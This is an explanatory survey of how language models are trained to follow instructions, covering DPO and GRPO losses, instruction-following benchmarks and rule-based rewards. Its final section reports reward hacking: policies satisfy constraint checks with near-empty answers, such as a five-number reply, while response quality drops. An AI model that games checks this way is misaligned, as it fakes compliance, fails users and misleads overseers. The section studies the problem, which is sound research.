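# Automatic reward signals for training language models to follow instructions

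## Instruction-following benchmarks and the training loop

Instruction following is a language model's ability to give the response a user asked for, in the form they asked for. For example, the instruction "Explain why the sky is blue. Use at most 80 words, use no commas, and write for a ten-year-old." contains one request (explain why the sky is blue) and three constraints, or conditions on the response: a length limit, a ban on commas and an audience. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) divide instructions the same way in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They count a response as following the instruction only if it gives a substantive answer to the request and satisfies the constraints. A good 200-word explanation answers the request but breaks the length limit, while the one-word response "Light" meets the length limit and contains no commas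 but doesn't explain why the sky is blue.

Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions in two stages. They first finetune it to imitate example responses. Then they run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Human raters are too slow and expensive to score as many responses as training needs, so researchers compute the score automatically. A rule-based check uses a short program, which for the sky instruction can count the words and commas and return pass or fail for each constraint. A reward model, trained on preference data, gives the whole response one number. A whole-response judge is a prompted language model that reads the response and returns a single verdict or score. Alternatively, a language model can first turn the instruction into a checklist of yes/no requirements, called items, and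 a grader (a program or another language model) then decides each item. "Reward source" is the general term for whatever computes the score, and "policy" is the usual word for the language model in training.

### The training loop

In each round, the policy samples responses to an instruction, the reward source scores them, and an update changes the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring responses more probable. Most experiments on instruction following use one of two update rules.

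Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, works on fixed pairs of a better and a worse response to the same instruction. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_w$ the better response and $y_l$ the worse one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how much a given shift away from the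 frozen copy counts. At the start the policy and its copy agree, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. (It can fall even while both lose probability, as long as the worse one loses more.)

The reward does not appear in that formula. It only determines which response is preferred and which is rejected, so a pair scored 3 and 2 trains the policy in the same way as a pair scored 3 and 0. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, partly compensate for this by selecting pairs. They sample two responses per instruction from the policy, score both against a checklist, and run DPO on only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one checklist item.

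Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the scores themselves, and it draws fresh responses from the policy as training goes on. For each instruction the policy samples a group of $N$ responses, and each response gets an advantage, which Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

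where $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th response, and the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards in its own group. A response with a positive advantage becomes more probable and one with a negative advantage less. The update works token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and for token $t$ of response $i$ it tries to raise

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

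The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the version that sampled the response. The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which removes the gain from changing any token's probability very far in one update. Another term penalizes drift from the frozen copy. $A_i$ is the same for every token in a response, so if a good explanation of the sky loses its reward over one comma, the update makes the whole explanation less likely, not just the comma.

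Suppose the policy writes four responses to the sky instruction, and they meet 3, 2, 2 and 0 of its three constraints. Under partial credit the reward is the share of constraints met, so the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0, with a mean of 0.583 and a standard deviation of 0.363. The first response has an advantage of (1 − 0.583) / 0.363, or about 1.15. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

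| Constraints met | Reward, partial credit | Advantage | Reward, all-or-nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | +1.15 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.61 | 0 | −0.58 |

(These figures divide by $N$ inside the standard deviation. Software that divides by $N-1$ shrinks every advantage here by the same 13%.)

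The choice of reward matters in the two middle rows. Partial credit mildly reinforces responses that still break the instruction, while the all-or-nothing reward treats a near miss like a total failure. If another response that meets two constraints replaces the perfect one, partial credit gives the three near misses +0.58 each and the failure −1.73. The all-or-nothing reward is zero for all four, so the group contributes no learning signal. Huang and colleagues describe learning stopping altogether when the rewards within groups become identical like this. Hard instructions with many constraints often produce such groups, at least early in training.

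Dividing by the standard deviation can remove information about how badly a response failed. When three of four responses tie and the fourth scores lower, the advantages are +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth, whether it missed one constraint or all of them. Some training runs, including Huang and colleagues', skip the division and use the plain difference from the mean.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compared two update rules, DPO and GRPO, under the same reward. Both runs used the same prompts and the same programs to check the same constraints, and both started from an 8-billion-parameter model in the open Tülu 3 family that had already gone through one round of DPO. GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench, whose constraints neither run had trained on, GRPO scored 30.6% and DPO 29.3%, a difference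 of about four of the benchmark's 300 prompts. From this starting point, the advantage of GRPO therefore looks large on familiar constraints and small on new ones. When training started from an earlier checkpoint that had only been finetuned, the IFBench gap was 3.4 points.

The comparison changes the training data as well as the formula. The DPO pairs came from five other models, while GRPO learned from the policy's own responses. Usable DPO pairs were also scarce, because each one needed a correct response and even the best of the five models met every constraint in only 26% of its completions. Of the fully correct completions, 54% had a single constraint to satisfy and 2% had five, so DPO had mostly easy examples to learn from.

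### Benchmarks that programs score

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built around constraints that a simple deterministic program can verify. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, output in JSON format or a ban on commas. To make the prompts, the researchers appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the results by hand. Two of the three constraints in the sky instruction would fit in IFEval, but writing for a ten-year-old would not, because no simple program can check it. The programs also don't check whether a response fulfills the base request, so a benchmark of this kind can miss bad answers.

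IFEval reports strict and loose versions of two accuracies. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met (Zhou and colleagues call each constraint a "verifiable instruction"). The strict version checks the response as it stands, which produces some false failures. For example, a response that ends with exactly the required phrase can fail because the phrase is in bold and the markdown asterisks prevent a match. The loose version applies every combination of three edits, including none (removing markdown asterisks, the first line, and the last line), and passes the response if any of the eight resulting texts passes. This produces some false passes, because removing the first line can bring a response that is too long under its word limit.

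A model's reported score depends heavily on which of the four accuracies a paper quotes. Viswanathan and colleagues measured all four for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a common starting policy, and got 72.5% (prompt, strict), 75.0% (prompt, loose), 79.9% (instruction, strict) and 81.8% (instruction, loose). The highest and lowest differ by more than 9 points before any further training, which is more than many of the gains that training papers report.

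IFBench, by Pyatkin and colleagues, uses IFEval's format and its strict and loose accuracy measures, but has 58 new constraints, which the researchers wrote by hand or collected from users. Most of its 300 prompts attach a constraint to an unreleased user request from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and human annotators checked that the two fit together. Many of the constraints are hard. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, another requires every word to have a prime number of letters, and a third requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the one before. In a multi-turn version, the model is given an ordinary answer and must rewrite it to satisfy the constraint.

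Peng and colleagues have an unrelated benchmark, also called IFBench, that tests reward models rather than how well a policy follows instructions. "IFBench" below always means the benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues.

### Benchmarks that judges score item by item

To cover constraints like tone or audience, several benchmarks break each instruction into requirements and have a language model rule on them one at a time. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, wrote 2,250 yes/no questions for 500 instructions. One instruction calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each opening with a numbered customer label, and a two-sentence summary at the end. It has eight questions, among them whether there are exactly ten reviews from ten customers and whether each is a single sentence. One review that runs to two sentences earns a "no" for its question. The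 score, the decomposed requirements following ratio, is the number of "yes" answers over the number of questions:

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of questions for instruction $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the response meets the $j$-th of them and 0 otherwise. Because the ratio pools questions across instructions, long instructions weigh more. The 248 instructions of the hard set average 6.3 questions each against 2.7 in the easy set, so the hard set makes up half of the instructions and 69% of the overall score.

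*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) grades difficulty by adding one constraint at a time. A request for five film recommendations becomes a request for five Chinese films at level 1, then for five Chinese films from before 1990 at level 2, and so on up to level 5. The 820 instructions cover constraints on content, situation, style and format, and mixtures of these. A further category adds distracting examples to the prompt instead of constraints. Programs score the closed-ended instructions, and a judge scores the open-ended ones, which make up nearly half of the set. The judge receives every earlier version of the instruction along with the final one, so that it can identify the constraint added at each level. On a sample of 100 cases, its verdicts agreed with those of human experts 88% of the time, compared with 79% when the researchers left out the earlier versions.

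FollowBench has three scores. The hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that meet all of their constraints, and the soft satisfaction rate is the average share of constraints met. The four responses to the sky instruction would get a hard rate of 25% and a soft rate of 58%. These are also their mean rewards under the all-or-nothing reward and under partial credit, so training on either reward directly optimizes something very close to the corresponding metric. The third score is consistent satisfaction levels (CSL). For each starting request, it counts how many levels in a row the model passes in full, starting from level 1, and then averages these counts. A model that passes levels 1, 2 and 4 of a request but fails level 3 scores 2 on that request. Viswanathan and colleagues expand the abbreviation as "Constraint Satisfaction Level" and describe it as a proportion of constraints,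 which doesn't match the original formula. In the original tests, GPT-4 had a CSL of 3.3, and its hard rate fell from 84.7% at level 1 to 61.9% at level 5, while its soft rate fell only to 72.3%.

A FollowBench score depends partly on which model judges the responses. Jiang and colleagues used a GPT-4 version from November 2023 as the judge, while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini. Comparing models within one paper is safer than comparing scores across papers with different judges.

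IFEval and FollowBench combine constraints only by adding one to another, according to the comparison table in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025). ComplexBench, which Wen and colleagues published in 2024, also includes sequences, where one step depends on the last, and conditional branches, such as "if the text is in French, translate it; otherwise summarize it". ComplexBench's instructions are substantially longer than InFoBench's, according to *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which draws on both. Yoon and colleagues report ComplexBench results as accuracy on four types of scoring question: word usage, meaning, format, and the usefulness and factual accuracy of the answer. Questions of the last type take the request into account, which no program in IFEval does.

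AdvancedIF, by He and colleagues (2026), uses expert-written checklists. It covers single-turn requests with many requirements, instructions that carry over from earlier in a conversation, and compliance with a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). Its overall pass rate is the share of responses that satisfy their entire checklist, and its micro pass rate is the share of checklist items satisfied across all responses. The two rates can differ widely. When Yoon and colleagues ran the single-turn part on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, it satisfied 56.8% of the items, but only 18.1% of its responses satisfied their entire checklist.

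### Benchmarks that score preference

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use instructions that resemble everyday user queries, with no list of requirements to check. A judge compares the tested model's response with one from a fixed reference model and picks the better one, and the score is the win rate. Language-model judges tend to favor longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate. A judge of this kind could well pick a lively explanation of the sky over a flat one even if the lively one contains a comma that the instruction prohibited.

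Readers need to know the benchmark version and the opposing model to interpret a win rate. With GPT-4o as judge, Huang and colleagues measured Qwen-3-8B, before any further training, at 55.2% on AlpacaEval 2 (52.6% with length control), 70.7% on the first version of Arena-Hard and 33.9% on the second. The scoring method also matters for training, because a reward source tends to do best on benchmarks that score responses the way it does.

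| Benchmark | Contents | Grader | Score for whole responses | Score for single constraints or items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 prompts, 25 constraint types | Programs | Prompt-level accuracy, strict and loose | Instruction-level accuracy, strict and loose |
| IFBench | 300 prompts, 58 constraints | Programs | Prompt-level accuracy, strict and loose | Instruction-level accuracy |
| InFoBench | 500 instructions, 2,250 questions | Judge | None | Requirements following ratio |
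| FollowBench | 820 instructions, levels 1 to 5 | Programs (closed-ended), judge (open-ended) | Hard satisfaction rate; consistent satisfaction levels | Soft satisfaction rate |
| ComplexBench | Long instructions with branches and sequences | Judge | None in common use | Question accuracy by constraint type |
| AdvancedIF | Expert-written checklists, single-turn and multi-turn | Judge | Overall pass rate | Micro pass rate |
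| AlpacaEval | Everyday user queries | Judge comparing two responses | Win rate, plain and length-controlled | None |
| Arena-Hard | Everyday user queries | Judge comparing two responses | Win rate | None |

### Where models stand on IFEval and IFBench

IFEval no longer distinguishes between strong models. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts when Zhou and colleagues tested it in 2023, and Pyatkin and colleagues note that by 2025 models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. IFBench was much harder that year, with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scoring below 50%. Those models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current frontier models perform. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues found that frontier models still differ substantially on IFBench, and that models whose developers trained them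 with reinforcement learning on instruction following, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek-V4, tend to score high. IFBench has also become more influential. Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, and several developers' technical reports use its constraint scores as their only measure of instruction following.

Most controlled training experiments use far smaller policies, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which have plenty of room to improve on IFBench. Yoon and colleagues' five starting configurations in that range averaged 27.0%. The Tülu 3 model in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments started at 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench. They attribute gaps like this to overfitting on IFEval's 25 constraint types, which is probably a large part of the explanation. But they also deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. Avoiding commas is presumably easier than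 writing only in words of prime length, even for a model that has never seen either benchmark, so the gap overstates the overfitting by an unknown amount.

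## Rewards from rule-based checks

A rule-based check starts from a constraint template, a sentence with one or more blanks. One template by Pyatkin and colleagues requires a given word to appear a given number of times. Filling the blanks with "light" and 4 produces a constraint that a researcher can append to the request "Explain why the sky is blue." Each template has its own checking function, a short Python program that takes the response and the chosen values as input. The values sit in a separate field of the training data, according to the inventory of constraint types in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026). After the policy writes a response, the training software runs the function for each constraint with the stored values and converts the results into a reward.

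The checking function also determines parts of the constraint's meaning that the template doesn't specify, such as whether "sunlight" counts as an occurrence of "light" or whether a capital L matters. The policy isn't given the code, but it gets more reward when its responses pass, so where the code's interpretation differs from the user's, training pushes the policy toward the code's.

### The reward for several constraints

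Pyatkin and colleagues call their method IF-RLVR, short for instruction following with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the result of the $i$-th check (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), $m_i$ is a multiplier and $w_i$ is a weight. The paper doesn't give values for the multipliers and weights. If they all equal 1, the reward is the number of constraints met. If the weights are $1/n$ instead, it is the share of constraints met, which is partial credit.

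Under standard GRPO these two versions train the policy in the same way. All responses in a group answer the same prompt, so switching from shares to counts multiplies every reward in the group by the same number $n$. The mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, and it cancels out of the advantage:

$$\frac{n r_i - n\,\text{mean}(r)}{n\,\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

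The reward can be the number of constraints a response satisfies or the share it satisfies. This choice matters in training runs that don't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. In those runs, counts can make the advantages for a prompt with five constraints five times as large as for a prompt with one, while shares keep all prompts on the same scale.

### The IF-RLVR recipe

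In 2024, Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used checking functions as a reward in the last training stage of Tülu 3, alongside math problems with known answers. The effect on instruction following was small. Pyatkin and colleagues measured the finished 8-billion-parameter model at 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench, 1.3 and 3.4 points above the DPO checkpoint before that stage. According to *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the Tülu 3 team also ran into over-optimization and stopped training when the model's general abilities began to decline.

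The other project, AutoIF by Dong and colleagues, removed the need for a person to write every function. A language model wrote the constraints, the functions to check them, and test cases for those functions. The researchers then used the functions that passed the tests to select data for finetuning and DPO. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) also had a language model write code to check constraints on length, format and keywords. They reviewed the programs by hand and found almost no errors.

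For IF-RLVR, Pyatkin and colleagues draw requests at random from Tülu 3's public finetuning dataset and append at least one constraint to each. The maximum number of constraints is between one and six, depending on the experiment. Most experiments use roughly 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The released data contain prompts with one to five constraints. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) reuses these prompts to study learning from several checks at once.

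The constraints come from the 25 types in IFEval, with wider ranges for the variables, and from 29 new types called IFTrain. The new types exercise basic skills such as copying, counting and putting words in particular positions. One requires the model to repeat the request without answering it, another requires square brackets around every word, and a third requires three paragraphs with an exact number of sentences and of words per sentence. Few users would ask for any of these, but the same skills are useful for more ordinary constraints.

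Randomly combined constraints can be impossible to satisfy, such as requiring a response to be entirely in capitals and entirely in lowercase. Pyatkin and colleagues keep a dictionary of conflicting constraints and don't put them in the same prompt. A list like this can still miss conflicts that depend on the values, such as a limit of 20 words with a keyword that has to appear 30 times. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's researchers started with an older set of synthetic prompts with one to ten IFEval constraints each, found it noisy and cut it from 56,000 prompts to 40,000.

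Some methods avoid impossible prompts without a list. Peng and colleagues start from an existing response and have a language model write constraints that the response already satisfies, so at least one valid answer should exist. Guo and colleagues have a language model attempt each new instruction several times and keep the instruction only if the pass rate falls within a chosen range. If the pass rate is very low, the instruction is too hard or contradicts itself, and they generate a new one. The pass rate also measures difficulty directly, whereas the number of constraints is only a rough proxy.

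Training uses GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, a sampling temperature of 1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Responses can be up to 2,048 tokens long, and 2,000 steps take about a day on eight GPUs.

GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy already produces some of the time. To test how much it could improve a model, Peng and colleagues sampled up to 64 responses per IFEval prompt from two finetuned models, one of them Tülu 3 before its DPO stage. The share of prompts with at least one fully correct response among 64 was more than 20% higher than the share that the models got right in a single attempt. So the models could produce correct responses to many prompts that they failed on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning could make those responses more likely.

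### Benchmark gains

IF-RLVR raised the Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint's IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained two other instruction-tuned models and three base models, which had only been pretrained. The base models have no scores from before IF-RLVR because they lack a chat format.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
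|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

These numbers come from the paper's tables. Its introduction gives slightly higher IFBench scores, 45.9% for the trained Tülu model and 54.7% for Qwen2.5-7B base. In the tables, 45.9% belongs to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the introduction's figure for Tülu may come from the wrong row. The introduction also measures Tülu's gain relative to the finished Tülu 3 model, not the checkpoint that training started from.

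The Tülu model's gains on IFBench vary a lot by type of constraint. Accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about individual words, from 35.2% to 64.3% on formatting, and from 13.3% to 36.7% on sentences, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting.

Some constraints in IFBench closely match ones in IFTrain, according to the lists in the paper's appendices, even though IFBench is supposed to contain only unseen constraints. Both include a constraint that puts a keyword at a particular position in a particular sentence, with practically the same wording. IFTrain also has constraints that require a palindrome and forbid repeating any word, while IFBench has ones that require ten palindromes and limit how often a word can repeat. At least four of IFBench's 13 word constraints have such a counterpart in IFTrain, and the Tülu model improved most in the word category. Its gain on IFBench is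 probably still mostly real generalization, since most of the 58 constraints have no such counterpart, but it likely overstates how well the model would do on constraints written without IFTrain in mind.

The Tülu model's scores on other tests changed little, except for a much larger drop in its AlpacaEval win rate. It lost about 1 point on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 2.3 points on the knowledge test MMLU.

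### What helps on unseen constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues varied one part of the recipe at a time, mostly starting from the Tülu checkpoint. The results come from one or two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and may not hold for larger ones.

Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results on both IFEval and IFBench than training on prompts with up to three. This is a bit surprising, because IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. The policy may learn more from harder combinations, or it may benefit from having more checks per prompt. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

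Pyatkin and colleagues trained on all 29 IFTrain constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the IFEval types. IFEval accuracy was highest with all 25, as expected when the training and test constraints are the same. IFBench accuracy depended much less on the number of IFEval types. The researchers conclude that a larger and more varied set of constraints helps generalization, which is plausible, but this experiment supports it more strongly for IFEval than for IFBench.

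**Variable ranges.** A model could learn to follow a limit of 30 sentences without learning to follow a limit of 5. To test this, the researchers trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40 and tested on limits between 1 and 20, with similar splits for other variables. The model consistently did worse on IFEval than when the training and test ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well as training on the matching range, and often better. Wider ranges take little effort to add, so there is little reason not to use them.

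**Missing categories.** The researchers also removed one IFEval category at a time from training. Removing length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval accuracy the most, while removing letter-case or format constraints barely mattered, with accuracy still at about 89.7%. These small losses are weak evidence of transfer from the remaining categories, because the model had the least to learn about letter case and format. Before IF-RLVR, the Tülu checkpoint already scored 94.2% on format constraints and 82.9% on letter case, compared with 79.3% on keywords and 68.6% on length.

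**Update rule and prompt selection.** Trained on the same prompts, GRPO beat DPO by a large margin on IFEval and a small one on IFBench. That GRPO run also scored far below the final Tülu model on IFBench (30.6% against 44.6%), although both started from the same checkpoint. One difference is that the comparison used only the 31,751 prompts that yielded a usable DPO pair, a filter that removes the hardest prompts. The lower score suggests that hard prompts matter for generalization, though the paper doesn't test this directly and the two runs may differ in other ways.

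The Llama and Qwen base models ended up 8 to 10 points higher on IFBench than the instruction-tuned models from the same families. For OLMo 2, the difference was 2 points. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning format, in which a base model writes out its thinking before the answer. This lets it count words or plan first letters before writing a sentence, which should help with IFBench's more unusual constraints. But the base models also had up to 10,240 tokens per response instead of 2,048, and they had no earlier finetuning to preserve. The Qwen base model is a poor general assistant after IF-RLVR, scoring 15.3% on GSM8K.

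**Conversation format.** Pyatkin and colleagues also trained on prompts in the rewriting format of IFBench's multi-turn version. Compared with training on single-turn prompts alone, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these prompts alone lowered its accuracy from 45.9% to 34.7% on single-turn IFBench and from 71.7% to 68.6% on multi-turn IFBench. Training on a mixture of both kinds, with no change to the checks, gave the highest accuracy on both versions, with 54.8% on single-turn and 72.9% on multi-turn prompts.

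### Rule-based rewards in recent open models

Developers of several open models now use rule-based checks as one reward among many. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, describes this most clearly. The developers trained the reasoning models, called Think, on 30,186 IF-RLVR prompts with up to five constraints, mixed with math, coding and general chat prompts. Instruction following made up 29% of this reinforcement learning data. For the non-reasoning models, called Instruct, they used 38,000 IF-RLVR prompts, or 22% of the data.

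Olmo 3's reward for instruction following is all-or-nothing, so many groups of responses can have no learning signal. If a policy meets each of five constraints half of the time, independently, only one response in 32 meets all five, and a group of 16 has no perfect response about 60% of the time. The Olmo 3 developers discard groups in which every response gets the same reward and keep sampling until the batch is full. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, they also removed easy prompts in advance by sampling eight responses to each prompt and dropping the prompt if more than five (62.5%) passed.

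*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model trained for 1,400 steps on Olmo 3's instruction-following data with a different reward, which gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 10. Responses without a well-formed reasoning section got no credit. The Instella report says Olmo 3 also used partial credit, but Olmo 3's own report, which is the better authority, explicitly describes an all-or-nothing rule. The two models differ in too many other ways for their scores to show which reward works better.

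Olmo 3's scores at each training stage show most of the improvement in the Think models arriving with reinforcement learning:

| Model | IFEval: finetuned | IFEval: after DPO | IFEval: after RL | IFBench: finetuned | IFBench: after DPO | IFBench: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Think 32B | 83.7 | 82.3 | 89.0 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| Instruct 7B | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
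| Instruct 32B | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

A later version of the 32-billion-parameter Think model, Olmo 3.1, reached 93.8% on IFEval and 68.1% on IFBench. The Think models gained about 13 points on IFBench during reinforcement learning, while the Instruct models gained 3. This fits the idea that reasoning helps with unfamiliar constraints, though the two groups of models also trained on different data mixtures.

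Mixing other tasks into Olmo 3's training did little harm to its instruction following. A run on instruction following alone reached a higher training reward than the mixed run, but its IFEval scores were similar, and its AlpacaEval scores fell as its IFEval scores rose. The developers think the mixed run's responses stay well formed because a language-model judge scores its answers to chat prompts. Even so, Yoon and colleagues found lower response quality in the released reinforcement learning checkpoints than in the DPO ones.

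*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that a first round of reinforcement learning across many domains raised the model's loose prompt-level accuracy on IFBench from 62.3% to 78.4%. Nvidia then trained a specialist for instruction following and factual accuracy. Its tasks included strict formats, instructions that change mid-conversation, and staying coherent over long conversations. Either a program or a language-model judge graded the responses. Nvidia added preference-based training to keep the specialist from overfitting to these tasks. The specialist reached 83.0% on IFBench.

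Nvidia trained the final model to match the token probabilities of this and other specialists on responses the final model wrote itself. It scored 81.7% on IFBench. Rule-based checks probably contributed a good deal to these scores, but the training also used many other signals, so the results don't show how much.

DeepSeek-V4 provides less direct evidence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process in which developers train specialists with finetuning and reinforcement learning, then merge more than ten of them into one model. DeepSeek also trained the model to judge responses as well as write them, which it says reduced the need for human annotations. Because its training included language-model judgment, a high IFBench score for DeepSeek-V4 isn't evidence that rule-based checks alone are enough.

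### What programs cannot check

Peng and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which simple rules can verify, from soft constraints, which require understanding the text. Length, format and keywords are hard, while style and content are soft. The request to write for a ten-year-old is soft. A program could measure sentence length or look for rare words, but a text can pass both tests and still confuse a child.

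Peng and colleagues measured the gap between hard and soft constraints on a reward-model benchmark called IFBench (not the benchmark of the same name by Pyatkin and colleagues). Each case has an instruction and two responses, and the task is to pick the response that follows the instruction better. Checking code written by a language model picked correctly in 60.6% of cases where the worse response broke only hard constraints, and in 13.2% where it broke only soft ones. Random guessing would get about half right. The code presumably gave both responses the same score in most of the soft cases, and a tie counted as a failure. The 60.6% figure shows that model-written checks can be unreliable even for constraints that a program could in principle verify. Peng and colleagues leave soft constraints to a language-model grader.

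Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints in real conversations are hard to check automatically, and that some of their own seem contrived as a result. A training set made only of checkable constraints overrepresents counting and copying and contains nothing about tone, audience or emphasis.

As on IFEval, the programs don't check whether a response fulfills the base request. Guo and colleagues give the example of an instruction to write a title for a blog post and put it in double angle brackets. A function that only checks for the brackets will pass a response that is just the word "title" between them.

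## When the checks pass and the answer gets worse

In reward hacking, a policy raises its reward from rule-based checks without answering any better, and sometimes by barely answering at all. Yoon and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a frontier model. When they asked it a question with no constraints, it wrote a full explanation, which three language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When they asked the same question but required exactly five numbers in the response, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This response passes the check because it contains five numbers, but the judges gave it 2.00.

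The other frontier models in the comparison showed a milder form of the same problem. All of them got high ratings on IFBench's requests alone and lower ratings once the constraints were added, and the models that satisfied the most constraints dropped the most. These models differ in many ways besides their exposure to rule-based rewards, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the rewards caused the drops.

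### What the checks leave out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what is missing from the reward. Call the request $x$, the constraints $c$ and the response $y$. A good response should be probable given both the request and the constraints, and the logarithm of that probability splits into three terms:

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(c \mid x, y) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

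The last term is the same for every response, so the best response has the highest sum of the first two. The checks directly measure $p(c \mid x, y)$, the probability that the response satisfies the constraints, but not $p(y \mid x)$, how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone. For example, "No. 0 1 2 3 4," satisfies its constraint but is a very unlikely answer to the question.

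In this argument, likelihood is a proxy for answer quality. This is reasonable if the model computing the likelihood usually answers requests well, but a likely response isn't always a good one, which matters for the remedies.

### What training on checks does to answers

The publicly released Olmo 3 checkpoints show this pattern. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the checkpoint after reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints than the DPO checkpoint before it but gave worse answers. Its responses were also less likely under the DPO checkpoint, given the request alone. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning included math, code and chat, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the checks.

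Yoon and colleagues therefore ran IF-RLVR themselves, with partial credit as the reward. They started from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning phase ("thinking"), and from the Tülu 3 8B DPO checkpoint. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five settings, and it fell most on constraints about individual words, where constraint satisfaction also rose most and responses became much shorter. For Qwen3-1.7B without thinking, the average response to an IFBench prompt shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

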